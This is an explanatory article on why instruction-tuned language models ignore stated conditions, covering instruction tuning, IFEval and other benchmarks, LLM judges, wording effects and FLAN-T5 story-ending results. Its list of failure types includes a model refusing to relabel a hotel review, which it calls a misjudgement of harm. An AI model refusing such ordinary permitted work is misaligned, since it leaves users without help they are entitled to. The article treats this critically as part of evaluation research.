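# Why instruction-tuned language models ignore instructions, and how far model size and tuning data explain it

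## Instruction tuning and what it means to ignore an instruction

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on instructions paired with good responses, so that the model follows instructions it was not trained on. Chatbots depend on this training, but tuned models still ignore parts of what users ask for. Often they do the familiar task and leave out the unusual part of the request.

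An instruction usually contains a task and one or more conditions. A condition, which many papers call a "constraint", is a single demand that someone can check or judge, such as a length, a format, a forbidden word or a kind of ending. An instruction-following failure is an output that breaks a condition the user clearly stated, even if the model did the task well.

Suppose a user gives a model the hotel review "The room was spotless and the staff were kind" and asks for a one-word label, "positive" or "negative", but wants the opposite of the true label. The correct output is "negative". A model that writes "positive" has classified the review correctly but not followed the instruction. "Positive" is the model's default answer, the one it would have given if the user hadn't asked for the opposite label. Papers often call this default the model's "prior".

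### Why pretraining does not produce obedience

A language model is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pretraining tasks. In next-token prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that did. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). In span corruption, developers remove stretches of a passage and train the model to restore them.

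Neither exercise rewards doing what a text asks. On the web, a hotel review and a request to label it might be followed by an answer or, just as easily, by more reviews, if the page was a worksheet. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the untuned model GPT-3 might write "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", which is a reasonable continuation of the text.

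A model that ignores an instruction is often still able to do the task. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. On this view, a model learns what praise looks like during pretraining, and tuning determines how it uses that knowledge when someone makes a request.

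### Tuning on instructions, then on feedback

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To test the model on unseen tasks, they sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the whole cluster under test out of training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. Versions tuned on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse on unseen tasks.

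The mechanics of instruction tuning differ little from those of pretraining. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes training items that each contain an instruction and a response. The model learns to predict each token of the response from the instruction and the response tokens before it. According to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), the conventional method counts prediction errors only on the response, not on the prompt. Training therefore pushes the model to use the wording of an instruction only as far as it helps to predict the response. In the hotel example, if the review alone reveals the answer in item after item, there is little pressure on the model to use the rest of the prompt.

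Chat models usually get a further round of training on feedback. The model for this was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the team tuned GPT-3 on a set of some 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
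3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors rating the models' outputs preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. So, at least in 2022, size alone did not make a model follow instructions.

Current recipes have more stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full, down to the individual datasets. After supervised tuning comes preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses. Then comes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output and rewards the model when the check passes. The recipe also includes instruction data in the late part of pretraining, so a present-day "base" model may already have been trained on many instructions,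 and pretraining and tuning are no longer as clearly separated as in the older papers.

### Architectures, parameters and families

Two Transformer designs recur in this literature. A Transformer is a network in which each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens. Amatriain, Sankar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer models*, distinguish the designs by which tokens each part can access. An encoder-decoder model reads the input with one network, the encoder, where every token can draw on every other. A second network, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time and has access to everything the encoder produced. A decoder-only model does both jobs with a single network in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the instruction to give the opposite label comes after the hotel review, an encoder takes it into account while processing the review, whereas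 a decoder-only model has to combine the two later, when it computes the answer.

FLAN-T5, the older model that appears most often in work on ignored conditions, is Google's encoder-decoder model T5 tuned on a large collection of academic tasks phrased as instructions. A chat model is a decoder-only model tuned on conversations and usually on human or automatic feedback. Developers have mostly moved to the decoder-only design, but *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents a new encoder-decoder family. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tests three sizes of it alongside newer decoder-only models.

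FLAN-T5's encoder-decoder design probably doesn't explain much of why it ignores instructions. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models from scratch, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and tuned all of them on the FLAN collection. Before tuning, the encoder-decoders did badly on tasks given without worked examples. After tuning, they matched or outperformed the decoder-only models. The 13 evaluation tasks were ordinary ones with no unusual conditions, so the result is only indirect evidence about why models ignore such conditions. Still, any comparison between FLAN-T5 and a modern chat model reflects differences in size, age and tuning data as well as design.

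Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and "scale" here means how many there are, unless training compute or amount of data is specified. Some models use only some of their parameters at a time. One version of Google's Gemma 4 has around 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active, and it is not obvious which number should count as its size in the claim that larger models follow instructions better.

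A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Comparing models within a family is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on scale, though the control weakens if the developer's design or training varies across sizes. For this reason, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) use five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. Closed commercial models lack this control because their makers often do not publish parameter counts. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) had to assume a size order for the GPT models they tested.

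### What "composition of tuning data" covers

The phrase covers the tasks in the data, the style of the responses, the kinds of condition the instructions impose, and the proportions in which all of these occur. It does not cover the number of examples.

Instruction-tuning datasets differ widely in their tasks. Wei and colleagues used academic datasets, many of them for classification and question answering. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, 3.5% were classification tasks and 45.6% were open-ended generation. The supervised data for the Olmo 3 chat model contain about 2.15 million prompts. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, roughly 15% of these are coding prompts, 14% come from a collection of real chatbot conversations, 6% are prompts with precise conditions, and 4% come from the old FLAN data.

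Response style depends largely on who or what wrote the responses. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources into expert annotation, distillation from larger models and self-improvement. The data can also carry an unintended style. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred responses in their preference data were longer than the rejected ones, so models tend to learn length along with quality. They filtered the chat portion to keep the length difference within 100 tokens.

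For the hotel review, the relevant fact about a dataset is whether any of its items require the model to answer a question about sentiment with the wrong sentiment.

### Five cases that look alike

When the output is not the one the user asked for, at least five different things may have happened.

1. **The model cannot do the task.** It cannot tell that the hotel review is favourable, and its label is a guess.
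2. **The model cannot meet the condition.** It classifies the review correctly but cannot carry out the reversal.
3. **The model gives its default answer.** It can classify and it can reverse, and it writes "positive" anyway.
4. **The model refuses.** It replies that it will not mislabel a customer's review.
5. **The instruction is ambiguous or impossible.** The review reads "The room had a bed and a desk", and a neutral review has no opposite.

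Strictly speaking, a model ignores an instruction only when it gives its default answer. Evaluations do not always distinguish this case from the others. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that existing benchmarks often fail to separate compliance from success at the task.

Inability to do the task is the easiest explanation to rule out. Farajidizaji and Raina give the model each text twice, once with a standard instruction and once with a request for the opposite sentiment. Among the items the model labels correctly the first time, the failure rate is the share on which it repeats the true label the second time. This is P(ŷₙₛ = y | ŷₛ = y), where y is the true label and ŷₛ and ŷₙₛ are the model's answers to the standard and non-standard instructions. On short film reviews, the smallest Qwen3.5 model labelled 82% correctly under the standard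 instruction, and on 94% of those it gave the true label again when told to reverse it, so a lack of skill at reading reviews cannot explain these failures. A model that chose between the two labels by coin flip would score 50% on this measure, so a failure rate near 50% need not mean that the model follows the instruction half the time.

Inability to meet the condition is harder to exclude. Li and colleagues asked models to swap label names on several kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 5% when it had to swap the labels on film reviews, but by 99% on a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They guess that the second task takes more reasoning, which makes the swap much harder. They may be right, since letting the model reason in writing helped a good deal. But a model that merely failed at swapping would score near chance, around 50%. A score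 near zero means that it gave the unswapped label almost every time, which suggests that it falls back on a default answer when the task gets hard. Inability and ignoring the instruction are hard to separate here, because a model may manage each step on its own and still fail to do both within a single word of output.

Whether refusals show up depends on the scoring method. Farajidizaji and Raina compare the model's scores for just two words, "positive" and "negative", and take the higher one, so a model that would otherwise refuse cannot. When models write freely, evaluators need to count refusals separately, because developers train models to refuse some requests. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that models would have to refuse certain instructions, and the Olmo 3 data include about 110,000 safety prompts. A model that refuses to relabel a hotel review has misjudged what is harmful.

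Careful evaluators exclude cases with faulty instructions before counting failures. Farajidizaji and Raina drop neutral texts for this reason. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an adjudicator that checks, for each apparent failure, whether the visible instruction clearly stated or entailed the broken requirement, and excludes the case if it did not.

### Three explanations and their remedies

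Suppose the evaluator has cleared all of that away and the model still writes "positive". There are three main explanations.

The first explanation is that a small model has enough capacity to learn the task, but not to combine it with an unusual condition. Wei and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2021: the tuning tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity and leave no room for the general skill of following instructions.

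Another explanation is that learned answers override the request. Training may have associated praise with the word "positive" so strongly that the instruction does not change the output, and a larger model may have the same association or a stronger one.

The tuning data may instead have taught the model the wrong behavior. If every sentiment question in the data came with the true label as its answer, the model learned to give the true label, and no example showed that the instruction could change the answer.

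Each explanation implies spending money on something different. If the problem is scale, the user should move to a larger model and pay more for every query. The Qwen3.5 results give this some support, since the 94% failure rate on film reviews falls to 9% at 27 billion parameters. If the problem is the tuning data, a developer can keep the small model and add examples in which the instruction changes the answer. This option appeals to people without a large budget. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) remark in *Large Language Model Instruction Following* that scaling up models is unrealistic for most researchers, and that many have worked on datasets instead.

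If a learned answer is overriding the request, a larger model may be a waste of money, and the fix is to change the prompting or training. For example, a user might ask for the true label first and its opposite second, or a developer might reward the model only when a check on the condition passes. Wording alone can change the failure rate a lot. Across three phrasings of the same request, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged a 50% failure rate on the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

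The explanations can also be true together, since the association between praise and "positive" may come from the tuning data, and a larger model may be better at overriding that association. Failure rates alone cannot show which explanations are correct. Farajidizaji and Raina make the same point about their own failure rates, which show when a model fails to follow the instruction but not why.

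## How an ignored condition is detected

To find ignored conditions, researchers check outputs with a program, change the instruction and compare the results, or have another language model judge the response. Each method can miss failures or report false ones, and none can identify the cause of a failure without further controls.

### Checking outputs with a program

The best-known program-checked test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts and 25 types of condition that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, and output in JSON, a format for structured data. To create the prompts, the team added one to three random conditions to a plain writing task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing,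 and then edited each prompt by hand.

IFEval produces four scores, because the evaluator makes two choices. One is what to count. The per-condition pass rate is the share of conditions met, and the all-conditions pass rate is the share of responses that meet every condition in their prompt. (Zhou and colleagues call these "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy.)

Scoring can also be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks the seven versions made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and a condition passes if any of the eight versions meets it. This helps when, for example, a model ends an email with the requested sentence but puts it in bold, which makes a plain text comparison fail.

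Suppose a model answers three prompts about a hotel:

| Prompt | Condition | What the model wrote | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No commas | No commas | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Under 30 words | 22 words | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | All lowercase | "Here you go:" on the first line, then lowercase text | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | "breakfast" at least twice | "breakfast" three times | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | End with "See you in May." | The phrase never appears | Fail | Fail |

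Under strict scoring, the model meets three of five conditions (60%) but fully satisfies only one of three prompts (33%). Under loose scoring, it meets four of five conditions (80%) and satisfies two of three prompts (67%).

The gap is smaller on the real test, IFEval, but it still matters. In 2023 Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43% on the strict all-conditions rate and 59% on the loose per-condition rate. Papers report different figures, so two published "IFEval scores" may not be comparable. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives the average of all four scores, which for PaLM 2 S would be 51%, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the two strict scores separately.

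Loose scoring also passes some responses that break the instruction. A response that is ten words over its limit passes if its first line is ten words long. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose scores to supplement the strict ones.

A program gives the same result every time it checks the same response, which is a big advantage. But IFEval's programs do not check whether the model did the task, so nonsense passes a condition that requires lowercase as long as it is in lowercase. A pass also does not show that the condition had any effect. In one IFEval prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink in under 487 words. The sample response is about ten words long, and a model that had never seen the limit would probably have passed too.

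### Changing only the instruction

Paired prompts test whether the instruction had an effect. The evaluator gives the model the same input twice with different instructions and compares the outputs. If the model always picks its most probable next token, only the instruction can explain a difference between the outputs. If it samples at random, the evaluator has to repeat each run, because outputs vary even when the instruction stays the same.

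Farajidizaji and Raina used this design for their reversed film reviews and for two other tasks. On multiple-choice questions they asked for an incorrect option, and on arithmetic problems they asked for twice the answer. They changed only the opening line of the prompt between the two runs. They scored both runs against the original correct answer, so high "accuracy" on the second run means the model ignored the instruction.

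Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, built a larger test on the same principle. They combined questions from five existing tests of knowledge and reasoning with 13 instructions, then tested models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and two versions of GPT-4o.

As a baseline, the model prints the correct option, either its letter or its text. Answer-modifying instructions require it to change that answer, for example by printing it backwards or adding one if it is a number. The correct output is known in advance, so a program can check the model's response.

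The team also listed likely wrong outputs, so that the program could sort many of the errors. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", another option is "London", and the instruction is to print the answer backwards:

- "siraP" is correct.
- "Paris" is an instruction-following error.
- "nodnoL" is a knowledge error, since the model reversed the wrong city.
- "London" counts as both.

Some outputs match nothing on the lists. Murthy and colleagues suspect that many of these are worse failures to follow the instruction.

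In the baseline condition, models had to print the answer's text instead of its letter. They scored about 20% lower on average, although this takes no extra knowledge. Instructions to modify the answer lowered scores by another 10% to 40% for models of up to 30 billion parameters, and by another 5% to 40% for larger models. On the overall benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.52. Scores rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.18 at 7 billion parameters to 0.42 at 72 billion. But size did not determine the ranking across families, since the 32-billion Qwen2.5 model scored 0.40 and the 70-billion Llama 3.1 model scored 0.35.

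Ambiguous instructions probably explain few of these failures. Two computer scientists followed 75 of the instructions by hand and gave the same output 93% of the time. One was correct on 99% of them and the other on 95%. It is harder to rule out that the models were unable to carry out the condition. Reversing a whole sentence letter by letter is difficult, and the two scientists also made mistakes on long answers.

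Murthy and colleagues also included distractor instructions, which do not apply to the question. For example, the model is told to add one to a numeric answer and print any other answer unchanged, but the correct answer is a word. Scores still fell by 5% to 20%. A model that ignored the extra instruction altogether would have answered correctly, so these losses are not cases of an ignored condition. The extra text seems to disrupt the model, and some of the loss on answer-modifying instructions may have the same cause.

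### Using another model as the judge

No short program can check whether an ending is sad or a tone is friendly, so evaluators give a second language model the instruction, the response and a list of conditions, and ask it to judge whether the response meets each one. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Human experts wrote a checklist of up to 20 criteria for each prompt, and a response counts as correct only if the judge passes it on all of them.

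The judge can be wrong too, so researchers test it against human labels. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to 141 instructions with 653 conditions in total, and annotators marked each condition as met, partly met or not met. Three annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the instructions. Their agreement was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

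The responses met 555 of the 653 conditions, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time but never detect a failure. Lee and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives equal weight to the labels "yes", "partial" and "no". They found that judges with good overall accuracy could still be unreliable on the "partial" and "no" cases.

They also tested consistency by running each judge five times on the same response and by rewording the response or the judge's prompt. The more accurate judges were not always more consistent. Letting a judge reason before giving a verdict improved its accuracy but did not always make it more consistent.

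*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 820 outputs, 429 of which broke their instructions. GPT-4.1 with a standard judging prompt judged only 57.4% of the outputs correctly. It missed most of the failures, passing 347 of the 429 bad outputs, partly because it tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. It wrongly failed only two good outputs.

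Su and colleagues' system reduces how much a language model has to judge. The model splits the instruction into separate conditions, writes a program for each one that code can check, and judges only the rest itself. With GPT-4.1, the system was right in 95.0% of cases. It still wrongly passed 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program. The method also depends on a capable model. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one condition in 508 of the 820 instructions, for example by writing a keyword search to check the topic of a text.

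Judge models and people sometimes disagree about what an instruction means. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes 176 cases in which a judge model rated a response as closely related to the instruction and human raters did not. In a typical case, the prompt was something like "Explain a belief" and the response defined the word "belief". Apart from this pattern, the judge agreed with people about as well on instruction following as on the other criteria.

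### Controls

An output that fails a check is not yet evidence that the model ignored the condition. The evaluator first needs four controls.

The failure rate expected from guessing depends on the task. It is 50% on the reversed reviews but only 25% when the model has to pick a wrong option out of four. A failure rate of 40% is therefore below chance on the reversed reviews but well above it on the multiple-choice questions. On the doubling task, guessing would almost never produce the original answer.

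**A no-condition baseline.** The evaluator runs the same prompt without the condition and counts how many outputs meet it anyway. The effect of the condition is the difference between the two pass rates:

P(pass | condition stated) − P(pass | condition left out)

For the 487-word limit on the ice-rink question, this difference is probably close to zero. IFEval's four scores do not subtract this baseline. The evaluator also needs the run without the condition to see the model's default answer and recognise it later.

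Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate already controls for whether the model can do the plain task, but this control can leave very little data when the model is weak. Their smallest model solved 8.7% of the 180 problems in one arithmetic dataset, so its failure rate there is based on about 16 problems.

Murthy and colleagues told models to put the final answer after the word "Response:", and their strict scoring looked only there. Some models wrote "the final answer is" instead, or used no label. This broke the formatting instruction, not the one being tested, so the team also ran a looser search for the answer before analysing errors. Farajidizaji and Raina avoid this problem by comparing answer scores directly, but for arithmetic they still have to extract a number from the text.

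### How much the wording matters

Even with these controls, a result may hold for only one phrasing of the condition. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra condition, and three change a detail of the condition or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions.

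GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%, the largest in the study.

These drops, including the small model's 61.8%, overstate how much accuracy falls on a typical reworded prompt, because any imperfect model scores lower when it must pass all ten versions. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, so its failures cluster on certain prompts. Some variants also change what the user wants. When Dong and colleagues counted only the original and its three rephrasings, GPT-5 passed all four 90.4% of the time.

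Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording more cleanly. They wrote 100 short requests, each with an exact word count, and changed only the sentence that stated the count. Each model answered every version three times. These are the average results for nine models:

| Wording | Responses with the exact count |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
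| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

The third wording is affirmative and did almost as badly as the negative one in the last row, so negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the low scores. For a condition requiring strict JSON output, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the plain request. One low-scoring wording was clear enough that five annotators unanimously read it as a demand for exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12 percentage points less often than with the plain request.

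Wording also changed how the models ranked. With the phrase "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the pairwise rankings among eleven models reversed, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. The effect of wording was smaller when the condition was easier. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance was 89.4% with the plain wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording.

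Wording can also affect the results of paired prompts. An unusual instruction is often longer than the standard one, or has the key word in a different place, and these differences may partly explain why a model seems to ignore it. The evaluator should try several phrasings before concluding that a model ignores a condition.

### Why a high IFEval score is now weak evidence

IFEval no longer separates the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in 2025, failing about 22 of the 541 prompts, so a few prompts can decide how the top models rank. Some of the original prompts were also flawed or ambiguous, and Dong and colleagues corrected them before running their tests.

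The test is also easy. Its prompts contain 1.54 conditions on average, by Purpura and colleagues' count. Few of those conditions conflict with an answer the model has learned to give. A model that can write in lowercase and avoid commas may still be unable to give a hotel review the wrong label when told to. Because the prompts have been public since 2023, a high score may partly reflect training on similar material.

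Researchers have built several harder tests for strong models. IFBench keeps the program-based method but has 58 types of condition. IFEval++ tests consistency across variants. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against the conventions models learn in training, so it comes closest to the problem of default answers.

AdvancedIF is broader, with 1,645 prompts that include long conversations and standing instructions from a developer as well as single complex requests. GPT-5 had the best average score in He and colleagues' tests, at 77.9%. The annotators kept only prompts that had already made a model fail, so the score doesn't show how often GPT-5 fails everyday requests. The scores also depend on o3-mini as the judge, and when training models, He and colleagues got better results from a judge they had trained for the purpose than from an off-the-shelf model.

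### Diagnosing one failed output

An evaluator can combine these methods to classify a single output as one of the five kinds of failure. Suppose a model is told to give the opposite label for a favourable hotel review, and the program marks its output as a failure.

1. **Read the full output.** If it contains "negative" and the program missed it, there was no failure. If the model declined to mislabel the review, it refused.
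2. **Have two people follow the instruction** without seeing the model's output. If they disagree about what the user wants, or agree that no answer is possible, the instruction is ambiguous or impossible.
3. **Remove the condition and run the prompt several times.** If the model usually gets the plain label wrong, it cannot do the task. If it usually writes "positive", that is its default answer.
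4. **Test the condition alone.** Tell the model that the label is "positive" and ask for the opposite. If it fails, it cannot meet the condition.
5. **Restore the full instruction and run it in several wordings.** If the model writes "positive" clearly more often than chance would predict, it is giving its default answer. If its answers look like guesses, treat the failure as an inability to meet the condition on this task, even though the model passed step 4.

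If the model answers "positive" only under the original wording, the diagnosis applies only to that wording. Conditions on length or tone have no single default answer, so in the last step the evaluator compares whole sets of outputs. If a model's responses are just as long with a 50-word limit as without one, and the model can shorten a text when that is the only task, it is ignoring the limit.

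## Story endings from FLAN-T5 and from chat models

Li and colleagues tested FLAN-T5 on flipped labels, where a program can check the answer. *Evaluation of Instruction-Following Ability for Large Language Models on Story-Ending Generation* (Hida, Ohmura and Sekiya, 2024) compares five sizes of FLAN-T5 with four chat models on story endings, which a judge has to assess. Larger versions of FLAN-T5 did better, but even the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did worse than chat models with 7 billion.

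### The task and the judge

The stories come from Possible Stories, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each item has the first four sentences of a story, four possible one-sentence endings, and a question whose answer is one of those endings. In one story, Jan laughs at a joke while drinking soda with her new friend Kate, and the soda comes out of her nose. One question is what probably happens next if both girls found the joke funny, and another is what happens if Jan is very self-conscious.

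Hida and colleagues used these questions as conditions on the ending. They gave each model the story and one question, and asked for a one-sentence ending that could answer the question in at most ten words.

The judge was DeBERTa, a small model suited to classifying text, which the team trained on half of the dataset. For each of 333 test questions from the other half, they replaced the correct human ending with the model's ending and left the three wrong ones in place. The judge then picked the ending that best answered the question. The score is the share of questions on which it picked the model's ending:

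score = (1/n) Σ 1[pᵢ = gᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions, gᵢ is the position of the model's ending among the four, and pᵢ is the position the judge picked. The term in brackets is 1 when the two positions match and 0 otherwise.

A judge that picked at random would give a score of about 0.25. But a model that ignored the question could score higher, because the other three endings answer different questions and the judge might prefer a bland ending to all of them. A run with the question left out would show how often this happens, but Hida and colleagues do not report one.

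The second measure is how much a model's endings differ when the questions differ. A separate model turns each ending into a vector that represents its meaning. For two endings to the same story, the difference is 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), which is zero when the vectors point the same way. The team averaged this over all such pairs. These are the results, with the FLAN-T5 sizes that Amatriain and colleagues list:

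| Model | Parameters | Score | Difference between endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 80 million | 0.399 | 0.427 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 250 million | 0.576 | 0.564 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 780 million | 0.660 | 0.608 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.684 | 0.568 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 11 billion | 0.753 | 0.596 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.891 | 0.538 |
| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 0.891 | 0.603 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 0.867 | 0.669 |
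| GPT-3.5 | not published | 0.858 | 0.629 |
| Human endings | – | 0.868 | 0.720 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models beat FLAN-T5-xxl by 46 questions out of 333, too many to be due to chance. They did not write better endings than people, though. The human endings score 0.868 because the judge makes mistakes, and the gap between 0.868 and 0.891 is only about eight questions. All four chat models score about as high as this judge can measure, so the score cannot rank them.

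### What FLAN-T5's failures look like

On the second measure, endings from at least the larger versions of FLAN-T5 varied from question to question. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the low scores, that FLAN-T5 writes the same ending whatever the user asks for. FLAN-T5-xxl's endings varied about as much as Llama2-7B's, and more than those of Mistral-7B, which tied for the top score. When Hida and colleagues used a different sentence model to compare the endings, FLAN-T5-xxl's varied more than either. Some of this variation may be random, since the team used each model's default settings and did not measure how much its endings differ when the question stays the same.

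The sample outputs show two kinds of failure. When the condition was that both girls enjoy the joke, FLAN-T5-xxl wrote "Jan would have to clean up the soda," which leaves out the condition. When the condition was that Jan is self-conscious, it wrote "Jan would have snorted less." This responds to the condition, but Jan has already snorted, so the sentence answers a hypothetical question and doesn't end the story. The prompt labelled the condition "Question", and a model tuned on a lot of question answering may have answered it as one. The judge rejected both endings, and its score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

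The team also compared the judge's decisions with human ratings. Two native English speakers used a 1-to-5 scale to rate 25 endings that the judge had accepted and 20 that it had rejected. For following the instruction, the accepted endings averaged 4.10 and the rejected ones 3.05. The two groups were almost equal in fluency and coherence, so good prose alone does not explain the judge's decisions.

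On the team's rating scale, however, a 3 means the ending follows the instruction moderately well. The raters therefore saw the average rejected ending as a partial success, so a score of 0.753 does not mean that FLAN-T5-xxl ignored a quarter of its instructions. The ratings are also noisy, as the two raters' scores for instruction following had a correlation of only 0.36. The 45 endings came from four models and the human writers, and about nine from each is too few to tell whether the judge is harsher on FLAN-T5 than on chat models.

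### The length limit

Hida and colleagues also ran the models with no length limit and with a limit of 15 words. These are the average lengths in words:

| Model | No limit | At most 15 | At most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.1 | 18.4 | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 23.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 37.7 | 16.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 38.4 | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 8.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

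FLAN-T5 barely changed the length of its endings in response to the limits, and Hida and colleagues call it insensitive to them. But its usual endings were already short enough to meet both limits, so even a model that followed the limits closely would have had no reason to change them. The chat models reacted strongly to the limits but still exceeded both on average.

This complicates the main result, because the score covers only the kind of ending. An all-conditions pass rate, which would also require ten words or fewer, would reduce the chat models' lead and might reverse it. The extra words may also have raised their main score. Hida and colleagues set the limit because a longer ending has more room to express the condition, and Mistral-7B's endings were still more than twice as long as FLAN-T5-xxl's.

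To test whether FLAN-T5 ignores length limits, an evaluator needs a limit that its usual output would break. FLAN-T5-xxl writes endings of about eight words when the prompt sets no limit, so the evaluator could ask for at most four words, or at least fifteen, and check whether the endings stay at about eight.

In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested limits of this kind on the chat version of Mistral-7B, not on FLAN-T5. They asked the model to continue pieces of web text. When they asked for one to five words, it complied 72% of the time. When they left the limit out and picked the most suitable of several outputs, only 2% were that short, so the instruction clearly had an effect. But when they asked for exactly five words, compliance fell to 12%. The model responds to a limit but is unable to hit an exact count reliably, which is different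 from ignoring the instruction.

### Why an 11-billion-parameter model lost

Size does seem to help within the FLAN-T5 family. Ni, Li and Li (2023), in *Unified Text Structuralization with Instruction-tuned Language Models*, found the same pattern on another task. They asked four sizes of FLAN-T5 to extract the facts from short biographies and "output as structured data", then scored by hand how structured each output was. The score rose gradually, from about 30 out of 100 at 250 million parameters to about 60 at 11 billion. But size cannot explain why the largest FLAN-T5 did worse than smaller models from other families.

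The most obvious possible explanation is the tuning data. FLAN-T5 was tuned on the Flan 2022 collection, which *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The collection has about 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks, most of which researchers made by converting existing academic datasets into instructions. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) attributes 1,554 of these tasks to one source, Super-Natural Instructions, but that source gets only about 25% of the weight in training. The original FLAN datasets, with some added dialogue and programming tasks, get 46%, and a collection called P3 gets 28%.

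Longpre and colleagues chose the weights partly by leaving out one source at a time and measuring the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Dialogue and programming data ranked last. This is a sensible way to train a model for exams, but it gives little credit to data that teach open-ended writing. The collection also contains no human feedback on responses.

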